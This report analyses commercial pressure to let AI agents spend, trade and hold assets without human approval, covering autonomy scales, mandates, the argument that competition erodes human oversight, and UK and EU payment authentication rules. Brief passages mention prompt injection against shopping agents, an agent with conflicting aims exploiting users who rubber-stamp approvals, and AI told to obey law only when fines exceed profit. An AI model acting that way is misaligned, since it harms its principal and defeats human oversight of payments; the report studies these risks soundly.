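# Commercial pressure to let AI agents spend, trade and hold assets without human approval

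## What it means for an AI agent to spend, trade or hold assets

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions, such as placing an order or sending a payment, for a person or firm called its principal. Automatic payment is old; autopay, for example, settles the same electricity bill every month. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a briefing by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues from the US law firm Fenwick, explains that an agent differs because it also makes choices to reach a goal the user has set. It may choose the seller, the item and when to buy.

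A principal can keep control of those choices in two ways. One is human approval, in which a person consents to a particular transaction before the agent carries it out. The other is a mandate, a standing permission to transact within stated limits without asking again. Asking takes time, and a person who is asleep or in a meeting cannot answer, so consumers and firms have a commercial reason to replace approvals with mandates and then to widen the mandates. Payment law, company controls and limits on ownership counteract this pressure. The rest of this report examines how strong the pressure is and whether law can withstand it.

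### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a filter for her coffee machine by Friday, for no more than £30. Someone could ask her a question at nearly every step.

1. **Instruction.** The agent turns her request into a search. It could ask her to confirm the model of the machine.
2. **Choice.** The agent compares sellers. It could show her a shortlist and let her pick.
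3. **Basket.** The agent fills a basket at one shop, and the full price, with delivery, is now fixed. It could ask her to approve the item, the seller and the total.
4. **Payment.** The agent presents her card details. Her bank accepts or refuses the payment, and may first make her prove who she is. In the UK and EU this is strong customer authentication (SCA), which calls for two independent factors, such as a device and a fingerprint.
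5. **Settlement.** The money reaches the seller. A card payment usually takes a day or more. A payment in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, can settle in seconds.
6. **Afterwards.** She gets a notification or reads a log. She can send the filter back or dispute the charge, but it is too late to withhold consent.

The checks at the basket and at payment serve different purposes. A fingerprint shows the bank that the cardholder is present, but not that she read the basket. If she taps without looking, she approves the purchase in name only.

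UK rules assume that the customer looks at each payment before it goes through. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, describes the expected sequence, in which the customer initiates the transaction, the firm authenticates it and it goes through. An agent with a mandate breaks this sequence, because the customer may have consented days or weeks before the payment, without knowing who the payee would be.

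### Paying, trading and holding

Authority to pay is the simplest kind. The agent spends money from the principal's account on goods or services, and the most the principal can lose on one payment is the amount paid.

Authority to trade, or to manage a treasury (a firm's cash and investments), lets the agent exchange one asset for another. A limit on each transaction is a much weaker guide to the possible loss here. An agent that may place orders of up to £1,000 can place fifty of them, and whatever it buys can fall in price afterwards. Mills reports that two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, already let customers connect their own agents to carry out trading strategies based on criteria the customers set. Robinhood also lets customers' agents spend by credit card, so one agent can both trade and pay.

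An agent with authority to hold assets keeps control of them between transactions. It might control digital tokens for years because it has the cryptographic key that moves them, regardless of who legally owns them. Requiring a person to approve transactions gives little protection here, because the assets can be lost if the key is lost or stolen, even if the agent never requests a payment. This authority is also harder to revoke than a payment card, which a bank can cancel immediately, because a principal who has no copy of the key depends on the agent to return the assets.

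### The scale of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out the five-step scale commonly used to describe how far an agent acts alone. They name each step after the role left to the user and treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Mills adopted the scale for retail finance, and GoCardless (2026), which collects bank payments for businesses, adapted it for payments in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*.

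| The person's role | Example in Mills | Payment example from GoCardless |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI summarises product terms | Customer pays each bill by hand |
| Collaborator | AI and customer compare savings products together | Customer sets up a Direct Debit once |
| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching and asks for preferences | AI flags a cheaper provider |
| Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | AI gets a payment ready and the customer signs it off |
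| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and logs them for review | AI manages recurring payments within set limits |

For money, the most important step is from approver to observer, where a mandate replaces human approval. The published definitions blur this step somewhat. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, an agent consults its approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that the user marked in advance as needing consent. An agent that requests approval for payments above £50 and makes smaller ones alone fits that definition, although most of its payments may go through without approval. Their observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, and cannot redirect the agent. Mills's observer is more involved, setting the boundaries and monitoring results. GoCardless's placement of the Direct Debit is also odd, because a Direct Debit is a standing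 permission under which nobody asks the customer about each payment, which makes it a forerunner of the mandate.

Mills expects few parts of financial services to move all the way to the observer end and become entirely autonomous. He advises the FCA to go no further than approver when it uses AI in its own supervision. The approver level also has a weakness, which Feng and colleagues list among their open problems. Users who lose interest start to rubber-stamp requests, and an agent whose aims conflict with theirs could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

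### Approving a transaction and approving a budget

When people approve a budget instead of individual transactions, they agree to payments before knowing the payee, the item or the price. Suppose the coffee drinker now lets her agent restock the kitchen, with a cap of £20 per purchase and £200 per month. If the agent buys ten things at £20 each, she has given one approval instead of ten. But the most she can lose from that approval is £200 a month for as long as the permission lasts, rather than £20. Without the monthly cap, the £20 limit would not limit the total.

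Mills points out that the budget also changes the question in a dispute from whether she agreed to a purchase to whether the agent acted within a delegation that was valid, still in force and properly scoped. Ten useless gadgets at £20 each would be within the caps. Only an allowlist (a list of payees, merchants or assets to which the agent is limited) or a narrower description of the purpose would rule them out, and every such restriction removes some of the convenience she gave the mandate for.

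Existing payment systems handle budgets poorly. Under UK open banking, customers can let outside firms see their accounts or start payments from them, but a person must click "approve". Mills finds that this form of consent cannot cover an agent acting over days or weeks. Newer systems try to record both the user's initial instructions and the final approval of a specific purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, keeps signed records of each, though Klungness and colleagues note that courts and regulators have yet to test such records.

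### Limits set by law, by contract and by software

A statute, a bank's terms or a line of code can impose the same £200 cap, but the cap's strength depends on which of them imposes it.

A legal limit binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and only a legislature, regulator or court can change it. An exemption can also weaken it, without changing its text, by taking some transactions out of the rule. A limit in a contract binds the parties, who can renegotiate it, and many consumer contracts let the firm change the terms on notice. If one party breaches the limit, the injured party can claim money afterwards. A software limit blocks the payment before it goes through. Klungness and colleagues describe how developers of crypto payments, for example, can set spending limits and slow the rate of transactions in code. But whoever controls the code can raise the limit in minutes.

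Telling an agent to spend no more than £30 does not create a software limit in this sense. The model may misread the instruction, or follow text that somebody planted on a web page to make it act against its principal (prompt injection). A dependable limit must be set where the model cannot change it, for instance in the bank's systems.

The law also affects human approval indirectly, by determining who pays for mistakes. In the US, a federal rule called Regulation E protects consumers against "unauthorized" transfers from their bank accounts. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent one's payment credentials counts as authorisation, and what follows if the agent then disobeys. Such uncertainty can preserve human approval even where no statute requires it. Mills argues that a regulated firm that cannot tell who bears a loss caused by someone else's agent will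 probably insist on its own human confirmation at each step. Clear liability rules could therefore speed up the removal of approval. The UK government intends to write such rules. According to GoCardless, the Treasury published a plan on 14 July 2026 in which it promised to consult on liability when agents transact and on ways to identify agents.

US licensing law may give developers a reason to give up the power to halt a bad payment. States license firms that control other people's money on its way to a payee. Klungness and colleagues think a tool that only carries out payments the user has already authorised is more likely to escape licensing, while a platform that can pause or redirect payments may face closer scrutiny, even if it built that power to stop fraud.

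### Who gains from wider authority

Users save time and sometimes gain money. Mills cites an FCA estimate that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK, and an agent could move some of it to accounts that pay more. Employers save the hours that staff spend on routine sign-offs. Agent developers get a product that can complete tasks, and they gain influence over which sellers and financial products customers see. Payment firms that charge per transaction earn more as transactions increase, even if users later regret some of them.

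Merchants hope for sales but are somewhat hesitant. PayPal's *5 key things UK businesses think about agentic commerce* (2026), based on a survey of 470 businesses, identifies the main barriers as data security and the cost of change rather than doubt about the opportunity. PayPal sells payment services to such businesses. In a GoCardless survey, only 21.7% of merchants were willing to pilot agents.

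### What consumers say they would allow

The most careful figures come from Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026). Yonder, a research company, surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026. The research was paid for by the FCA, which wanted it to inform Mills's review. The FCA has no payment product to sell, but it has a duty to promote growth and competitiveness. Each respondent read about one of five uses of AI, in three versions that gave the AI increasing autonomy. The table gives the percentage who would definitely or probably use each version.

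| Group or use | AI only recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within preset instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Respondents who already use AI | 48 | 40 | 28 |
| Moving money between own accounts | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| Switching financial products | 39 | 31 | 21 |
| Managing insurance | 46 | 39 | 24 |
| Borrowing and credit | 35 | 31 | 21 |
| Saving and investing | 34 | 28 | 20 |

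Moving money is the least popular use in every column, but removing the approval step lowers its support by only five points, compared with fifteen for insurance. Most people's objection seems to be to AI having any access to the account. Only 4% of all respondents would definitely use the version that acts alone, and 41% definitely would not. None of the five uses was ordinary shopping, and answers about imagined products are a weak guide to behaviour.

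Surveys from firms with a stake in agent payments report higher figures, largely because their questions are easier to agree to. GoCardless reports that 64% of the UK consumers it surveyed would let AI handle their regular payments if they still set the limits or gave the final approval. Only 12.1% were very comfortable, while 51.7% were conditionally comfortable and 36.2% were uncomfortable. Asked for their top three requirements, 45.3% included approval every time, the most common choice. The 64% figure is therefore not evidence of support for dropping approval. GoCardless expects demand for approval to ease as people become familiar with AI payments, as it did for contactless cards, and the firm would benefit if that happened. In its separate survey of 300 payers, over half would want the final say even on transactions of up to £25.

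*40% of Brits would let AI agents handle routine shopping tasks* reports on a September 2025 survey of 2,000 British and 2,000 American adults, which the polling company OnePoll conducted for Checkout.com, a payment processor. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026), from the payments trade publisher PYMNTS, gives a higher figure, based on 2,299 US adults, but PYMNTS also found that they drew firm boundaries where money is concerned.

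In some countries, people may already be using agents to make payments before these questions are settled. Mills cites 120 million agent-initiated transactions at Alipay, the Chinese payment company, in one week of February 2026. But an agent can initiate a payment that its user then confirms, so this figure doesn't measure how many transactions went through without a person's consent.

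## The argument that competition removes human approval, and the objections to it

Only a fifth of the UK adults in the Yonder survey said they would use AI that acts alone on their finances, even within preset instructions. Some writers on AI risk give a reason to doubt that this reluctance will protect human approval. They argue that firms that stop to ask for approval will lose business to firms that do not, which this section calls the erosion argument. The works that make this argument go much further and conclude that humanity could lose control of its economy or its future. The narrower claim about payments is easier to check and could be true even if that forecast is wrong.

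### The four premises

1. Delegating costs less than asking. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a story, which he labels hypothetical and speculative, in which companies hand work to AI because it is cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labour. People check its output carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies stop checking "in the name of efficiency". They then set the AI broader goals and give it access to bank accounts so that it can carry them out.

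2. Firms that delegate win business from firms that ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage and might not survive.

3. Firms that hold back must follow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add that dependence reinforces itself, because a business needs AI to keep pace with other businesses run by AI, and its staff lose the skills to take over again. Nobody sets out to surrender authority. It passes to AI through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money.

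4. Lawmakers face pressure to permit what firms already do. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes, and they note that AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation. Rules that require human oversight or restrict AI ownership of assets sacrifice some economic value. The more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps.

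Managers would still choose how much to delegate at every stage. Hendrycks replies that this control is often nominal, because people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them in business rather than what they would prefer.

These premises rest mainly on reasoning about incentives. Hendrycks offers evidence that competition has eroded safety, but it concerns the design of AI models. Developers moved from chess programs with rules that a person could inspect to deep learning systems that perform better and are much harder to understand. The second and third premises depend on how many customers leave a shop because it asks them to confirm a purchase, which that history doesn't show.

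### A test of when approval pays

A simple inequality makes the dispute more precise. Approval pays for whoever decides whether to require it when

d × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that a payment is bad, d is the share of bad payments that a check catches, and L is the decider's loss from a bad payment. The cost of the check, c, includes the person's time, the delay and any lost sales.

In an invented example, one in a hundred $40 purchases is bad, and a check catches 80% of the bad ones. If the shopper bears the whole loss, checking saves her an average of 0.8 × 0.01 × $40, or 32 cents, per purchase. Checking takes her 30 seconds, which costs 20 cents if she values her time at $24 an hour, so she should keep approval.

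By the same figures, checking a purchase under $25 costs her more than it saves, so it makes sense for her to let the agent buy small things alone and ask about larger ones. If the agent improves until only one purchase in a thousand is bad, the threshold rises to $250.

The result also depends on who decides. Suppose a shopping service bears $10 of each $40 loss, in refunds and complaints, and a card issuer bears the other $30. Asking for approval costs the service 5 cents per purchase, for running the prompt and for sales that shoppers abandon altogether. If a rival then starts selling without asking and 3% of shoppers switch to it, the service loses the $4 profit it would have made on each of them, which adds 12 cents per purchase to the cost of asking.

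| Who decides | Loss avoided by checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper who bears the whole $40 | 32 cents | 20 cents | Keep approval |
| Shopper whose card issuer refunds $30 | 8 cents | 20 cents | Drop approval |
| Shopping service that bears $10, no rival | 8 cents | 5 cents | Keep approval |
| The same service, with a rival that does not ask | 8 cents | 17 cents | Drop approval |
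| Everyone's gains and losses together | 32 cents | 25 cents | Keep approval |

The last row includes the shopper's time and the service's 5 cents, but leaves out the 12 cents from lost sales, because the rival makes those sales instead. Competition can push checking below the level that is best for society, because the service reacts to lost sales, which are not a loss to society, and ignores losses that fall on the card issuer. Once both firms have stopped asking, neither has an advantage, there are more bad purchases, and a firm that restored the prompt alone would lose customers.

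Whether competition removes human approval depends largely on who pays the other $30. If shoppers pay it and can see which service makes fewer mistakes, some will prefer the careful one, and competition will favour checking. If the card issuer pays, shoppers have little reason to accept the delay that checking causes.

The inequality understates the value of a check if mistakes repeat. An agent tricked into buying from a fake shop may do so ten times before anyone notices, which would make L $400 rather than $40. The inequality overstates the value if people stop reading what they approve, because d then falls towards zero.

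### Losses as a brake on delegation

Competition hurts firms that delegate too much as well as firms that delegate too little. If a company's agent pays forged invoices, the company loses money, its insurer raises the premium and its more careful rivals gain. Firms could therefore settle near the right level of checking without any law. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a similar trade-off between the gains from automation and the costs of verifying and governing what agents do.

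Hendrycks accepts that some economic incentives favour safety, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. For payments, the strength of the incentive for safety depends on the kind of loss. Frequent small losses show up quickly in a firm's accounts, so the firm can correct its mistake. Rare large losses give it much less reason to be careful. Suppose a firm saves $1.7 million a year by dropping checks, but accepts a 5% chance each year of a $50 million fraud. The average loss is $2.5 million a year, which is more than the firm saves. But the firm has a 77% chance of going five years without the fraud, and in that time it can charge less than rivals that kept their checks.

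A firm with few assets may not be making a mistake by removing human approval. If it has only $10 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, its own average loss is $500,000 a year, and its customers and creditors bear the rest. Losses therefore deter firms only to the extent that the firms have to pay them, so liability rules matter a great deal.

### The gains from limited delegation

A company may get most of the benefit of an agent without giving it full authority. Gong argues that the economic value comes from widening the set of actions agents can safely take, rather than from giving them as much autonomy as possible. He calls this "bounded autonomy", in which the agent works within a mandate, leaves records that others can check, and hands some decisions to a person.

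Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a month and 900 of them are small. If the agent makes the small ones without human approval, staff have only 100 left to approve. Approving those might cost $500 in staff time and protect most of the company's money. The company would gain little by dropping these approvals too, so the commercial pressure to do so should weaken.

Gong also cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 75% of UK financial firms used AI. Of the reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. This fits his account, but it is weak evidence of how much autonomy firms will eventually give agents that can make payments, because the survey covered all kinds of AI and is now two years old.

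Gong wants firms to delegate as much economic action as they safely can, so the boundary would shift toward more delegation as the technology improves. This is reasonable if agents do make fewer bad payments. But a firm usually has to judge an agent's reliability from its record, and a clean record can mislead. If one payment in a thousand is bad, an agent still has a 61% chance of making 500 payments without a bad one.

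The other terms can change too. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that staff lose their skills, checks will catch fewer errors. Waiting an hour for a manager also becomes a greater disadvantage when suppliers' agents answer in seconds. Limited delegation may therefore be a step towards wider delegation. The pressure will probably weaken as the payments that still need approval get larger, but the objection doesn't show at what point it would end.

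### Rules that bind every competitor

If the law makes every shopping service ask for approval, none loses customers by asking. In the example above, the extra 12 cents disappears and the service again compares 8 cents with 5. Firms might even welcome such a rule, since they would prefer to ask if their rivals did too.

The main proponents of the erosion argument think law can still help. Hendrycks recommends regulating AI as the United States regulates aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design before it enters service. He credits this system with aviation's safety record, including a 95% fall in US commercial aviation deaths over 20 years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend legal frameworks that set basic constraints on AI agents.

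However, a common rule also rewards services that break it. If every other service asks for approval, one that secretly does not could save 5 cents per purchase and attract perhaps 12 cents' worth of business, while bearing 8 cents in bad purchases. It would gain 9 cents per purchase, or $900,000 a year on ten million purchases. If the regulator has a 10% chance of catching it each year, only a penalty above $9 million makes the breach unprofitable. Hendrycks expects some less responsible companies to instruct their AI to obey the law only when the fine would exceed the profit.

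Aviation is also easier to regulate, because inspectors can examine an aircraft and crashes become widely known. Regulators would find it much harder to tell whether a person read a payment request before tapping "approve".

Another weakness, Kulveit and colleagues argue, is that limits on AI work much less well unless many countries adopt them, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind those that do not. This problem is probably less serious for consumer payments than for industry as a whole, since a regulator can impose conditions on the domestic banks and card issuers that foreign services use to collect payment. It is more serious for assets that people can move without a bank.

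### Public resistance

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios such as the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that strengthens the trend towards people losing influence. People in these scenarios mostly look on as this happens. Jedlička finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, and argues that the scenarios do not convincingly explain why people would fail to respond.

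He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the 2023 strike in which screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. He also expects different outcomes in the European Union, China and the United States, because their institutions differ. For payments, a similar response might begin with fraud victims complaining to their bank and their representatives, and end with a stricter law. Customers could also switch approval back on.

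Defenders of the erosion argument can supply some of the missing explanation. Many payment losses are small and fall on people who have no connection with one another. A refund removes the victim's reason to complain, even though someone else pays for it. Customers gain a little convenience each time an approval prompt is removed, while the few firms that gain most can afford to lobby. People may therefore fail to respond simply because no individual has lost enough to make the effort worthwhile.

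Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he does not specify when resistance succeeds. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. His mechanisms mostly concern jobs, political conflict and close relationships with AI, which stir stronger feelings than a prompt to approve a payment. His critique is persuasive against the idea that erosion is inevitable, but it is little help in judging whether a particular spending limit will last.

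### Four ways a limit can fail

A legal limit can stop working even if the legislature never repeals it. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every purchase over $25 by an AI agent.

| Type of failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A legislature or regulator abolishes the rule | Agents may now make purchases of any size without approval |
| Exemption | The rule remains in force, but a provision takes some transactions out of it | Purchases from shops the customer has used before no longer need approval |
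| Workaround | A lawful arrangement obtains the result that the rule was meant to prevent | The customer approves one $500 transfer to a prepaid balance, which the agent then spends freely |
| Nominal approval | A person approves transactions without examining them | The customer approves 60 purchases in one tap |

Repeals and exemptions are easy to find because they are written into the law, whereas a workaround is visible only in how firms arrange their business. Nominal approval is the hardest to detect, because the records show a person consenting to every payment. Better signs are how long people take to decide and how often they refuse. Such approval lets the firm comply with the rule at little cost, but it prevents few losses.

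A firm may also simply break the rule. The limit then remains, and the outcome depends on enforcement.

### What each side predicts

If the erosion argument is right, we should expect limits to weaken wherever delegation saves a lot of money, and rarely to recover. We should also expect pressure for change to come from the firms that save the money, and other people to bear a good part of the losses. Exemptions, workarounds and nominal approval would probably be more common than outright repeal, because they give firms much of what they want and attract less attention.

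If the objections are right, competition will remove human approval in some cases but not others. Companies that bear the losses from their own mistakes are likely to keep human approval even where no law requires it. If limited delegation yields most of the benefit, spending caps should rise for a time and then level off, with people still approving large or unusual payments. Laws that bind all competitors should last where regulators can detect breaches. Jedlička's critique suggests that some limits will return after a scandal, and that limits will come to differ between countries.

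The disappearance of a limit does not by itself prove the erosion argument. Dropping approval is sensible if agents become so reliable that checking them costs more than it saves, even counting everyone's losses. The argument gains support when firms removed a limit and left others to pay for the resulting mistakes. It can also be tested over a longer period against older limits on ownership, some of which gave way under commercial pressure while others lasted for decades.

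## Payment authentication in the UK and EU and its growing exemptions

No UK or EU law requires a person to approve each purchase an AI agent makes. The closest rule is strong customer authentication (SCA), which requires payers to prove their identity with two independent factors. Lawmakers designed it to prevent fraud, but it also interrupts customers as they pay. Shops and payment firms therefore have a reason to want it loosened, and the same reason would apply to an approval rule for agents.

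### What SCA requires

The two factors must come from different categories: knowledge (such as a PIN), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (a physical trait such as a fingerprint). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* adds that the payer must know the amount and the payee. For online payments, a requirement called dynamic linking ties the check to both.

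Suppose a man buys shoes online for £60. His bank sends his phone a message showing the amount and the shop's name. He approves it with his fingerprint, and the phone returns a code valid only for that amount and shop. If a thief changes the amount to £600, the code no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment.

A bank that follows these steps has reached a person when he pays and shown him the price and the payee. SCA therefore comes close to a legal duty to ask a human, but it falls short because a fingerprint identifies him without showing that he read the message. An agent that knew his password and could read the codes texted to his phone might supply two factors without him. Banks generally forbid customers to share these details, but a bank may be unable to tell who typed them.

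### The exemptions and their limits

Strong customer authentication (SCA) had exemptions from the start. The EU's technical standards on SCA, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, list them, and the UK has its own version with amounts in sterling. When an exemption applies, a payment provider, such as a bank, may skip SCA but does not have to.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish fraud rates for each exemption across the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The table lists the main EU conditions alongside card fraud rates for the second half of 2024 from their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025).

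| Exemption | Main condition | Fraud as % of card payment value |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | Up to €50 per payment, with SCA again after €150 in total or five payments | Below 0.005 |
| Low value, online | Up to €30 per payment, with SCA again after €100 in total or five payments | 0.11 |
| Trusted payee, online | The payer has put the payee on a list held by the bank, using SCA to do so | 0.02 |
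| Recurring payment, online | Same amount and same payee each time, with SCA for the first payment | 0.13 |
| Transaction risk analysis, online | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | 0.08 |

Further exemptions cover toll gates and other unattended terminals, transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank, and secure payment systems that companies use.

Transaction risk analysis is the most flexible of these because its limit rises as the provider's fraud rate falls. For online card payments, the provider can skip SCA up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06% and up to €500 at 0.01%. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.08% could exempt a €90 pair of headphones but not a €200 coat. It could exempt the coat if it cut its rate to 0.05%.

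Each payment must also pass an automatic check in real time. In the UK version, described in the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), the provider looks for abnormal spending or behaviour and considers where the payer and payee are. If the provider cannot class the payment as low risk, it must apply SCA.

### Payments that the merchant initiates

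The law requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when the payer initiates an electronic payment, so card payments that the merchant initiates need no exemption. For example, a gym initiates the payment when it charges a member's stored card each month. The member passes SCA once, when she agrees to the mandate, and the gym can then charge her without it.

Unlike payments under the recurring exemption, these charges can vary in amount. A phone company can collect £12 one month and £40 the next. The customer has approved the arrangement but may learn the amount of a payment only after the company has taken it.

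In 2024, merchant-initiated payments made up 22% of online card payments made without SCA, and transaction risk analysis accounted for 29%. Providers reported another 26% as outside the scope of SCA for other reasons. The EBA and ECB consider that share high, given their past guidance on what counts as out of scope, and want further investigation of whether providers are applying the rule correctly.

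In late 2024, SCA covered 40% of card payments by number and 64% by value. Contactless payments explain most of the gap between the two shares. In early 2022 the shares were 38% and 67%, so the exemptions did not clearly grow over this period.

### Fraud with and without SCA

Within the EEA, card payments without strong customer authentication (SCA) had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. Where the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without SCA as with it. The EBA (2025) also reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require SCA.

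These comparisons are consistent with a large benefit from SCA, but they do not isolate its effect. Thieves choose where to use stolen card details, so some of the fraud outside the EEA may have moved there from inside it. Providers also choose which payments to exempt, and payments abroad differ from domestic ones in other ways besides authentication.

The average fraud rate for online card payments, 0.091%, is a fairer benchmark for individual exemptions than the 0.033% average for all card payments, which includes much safer shop payments. The EBA and ECB note that most exempted online payments had fraud rates above the 0.033% average. Compared with the online average, payments exempted after risk analysis have about the same fraud rate, payments to trusted payees have a much lower one, and recurring payments have a higher one. Merchant-initiated payments also have a higher rate, 0.12%,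 so a single authentication at the start seems to give limited protection against later fraud.

The pattern reverses for credit transfers, in which the payer sends money from a bank account. Transfers with SCA have a higher fraud rate than those without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks using SCA for larger and riskier transfers while exempting safe ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts.

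Fraudsters also get past SCA by tricking payers into sending the money themselves. This accounted for 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. A victim who believes he is talking to his bank will provide the fingerprint himself. SCA confirms that he is the account holder, but it cannot detect that he has been deceived. Human approval therefore gives weak protection when the human is the target of the fraud.

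### The cost in lost sales

There is much less evidence about the burden on customers. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the UK Treasury cites the Future of Payments review, conducted independently for the government, which found that the strong customer authentication (SCA) standards had reduced fraud but also caused "burdensome frictions" for customers. The Treasury does not say how many customers fail the check or give up on their purchase.

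That number could easily decide the question. At a fraud rate of 0.08%, thieves take €800 of every €1 million of online purchases exempted after risk analysis. If SCA would prevent half of that, it would save €400. Shops that make €10 of profit on every €100 of sales would lose the same amount if SCA drove away €4,000 of sales. SCA would therefore cost the shops more than it saves if it stopped more than 0.4% of purchases by value.

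This sum overstates the cost to society, since a customer who gives up at one shop may buy the same thing at another. It also assumes that thieves would not exploit a wider exemption, although the EBA warns that new types of fraud often target exempted payments. Providers must report fraud to regulators, but shops and payment firms hold the best data on abandoned purchases, and they gain from lighter checks. Regulators should therefore be wary of loosening SCA on the basis of abandonment figures they have not checked.

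### The UK contactless limit

The UK has abolished its contactless limit, a numerical cap on payments made without an authentication check. The limit is useful evidence even though a software agent cannot tap a card on a shop terminal.

Contactless cards arrived in the UK in 2007 with a limit of £10 per payment. The limit rose in steps to £30, then to £45 early in the pandemic in 2020, and to £100 in October 2021. By then the rules allowed a contactless payment of up to £100 without SCA if the customer had spent no more than £300, or made no more than five payments, since last proving her identity.

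On 19 March 2026 the FCA removed all three figures. A provider can now skip SCA for any contactless payment that it identifies as low risk. The change is meant to give banks and other payment providers more flexibility, according to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025).

Computer Weekly's *Contactless payment limit removal will happen overnight, but change won’t* traces the push for this change to a letter that the FCA, the regulator, sent to the prime minister in January 2025. The FCA's reasons were flexibility for firms and customers, experience in the United States, and fairer competition with digital wallets such as Apple Pay, which have no such limit. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the FCA also argued that firms would have an incentive to improve fraud prevention, because only those with strong controls could use the new freedom. Firms would still have to refund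 customers for unauthorised fraud.

Lewis reports in *Hold onto your cap* that more than three in four customers surveyed and eight in ten banks did not want a higher limit. He describes the change as part of the FCA's commitment to cut red tape and improve productivity.

Most banks then kept the £100 limit. Which?, a consumer organisation, contacted 13 providers, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Monzo, and all said they had no immediate plans to raise or remove it. LBC reported that several were keeping it under review. The FCA had expected this response. Its amended guidance encourages providers to consider letting customers set their own limits (Lewis Silkin, 2026), and six of the 13 providers already let customers choose one below £100. No UK bank seems to have raised its limit in the months since.

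### Whether the duty to refund explains the banks' caution

A bank that must refund a stolen payment has a reason to keep the check that prevents it. An unnamed banking IT specialist told Computer Weekly that each bank's choice would depend on how well it detects misuse and who pays for it. Phone payments support this explanation. Banks allow them above £100, and a face scan or fingerprint normally confirms who is paying, so banks seem concerned about the lack of an identity check rather than the size of the payment.

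However, banks already had to refund unauthorised payments when the limit rose to £100 in 2021, so that duty alone cannot explain why they accepted that rise but declined the next one.

Expected losses also look small. Chris Skinner, a financial technology commentator, told Computer Weekly that contactless fraud costs about 1.3p per £100 spent. At that rate, the bank would lose an average of 2p to fraud on a £150 payment. The true figure would probably be higher, since a card with no cap would be more attractive to thieves, but even at ten times the rate the average loss would be only 20p.

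More importantly, banks would gain almost nothing by raising the limit. A customer spending £150 can enter a PIN in a few seconds or use a phone, so the bank rarely loses the payment by keeping the limit. City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers* reports that the average contactless payment is £18, and that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, gave low consumer demand as the reason for keeping the cap. UK Finance also says that card terminals, and the industry rules that govern them, must change before shops can take contactless card payments above £100, so a bank that raised its limit alone would achieve little.

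The duty to refund probably matters, then, because even a small expected loss is enough to deter a bank that gains almost nothing by taking the risk. The contactless case is therefore weak evidence about AI agents. Entering a PIN takes seconds when the customer is standing at the till, but an agent shopping at 3 a.m. may have to wait hours for its principal to wake up. Providers would gain much more by removing that delay, so the same duty to refund might not deter them.

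### Reform in the UK and EU

The UK government has committed to begin revoking the SCA provisions in the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The FCA would replace them with authentication rules based more on outcomes. Firms would have to achieve a level of security, but not necessarily by a prescribed method. The FCA could later amend those rules without new legislation, so a requirement to involve the customer would be easier to adapt to agents and also easier to weaken.

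In July 2026 the Treasury asked, in Question 15 of its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating to support payments by agents. The Treasury wants the UK to lead the world in such payments and says the existing regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate it. It asks how to change the rules so that agents can pay safely, which gives respondents little opportunity to argue that a person should approve every payment.

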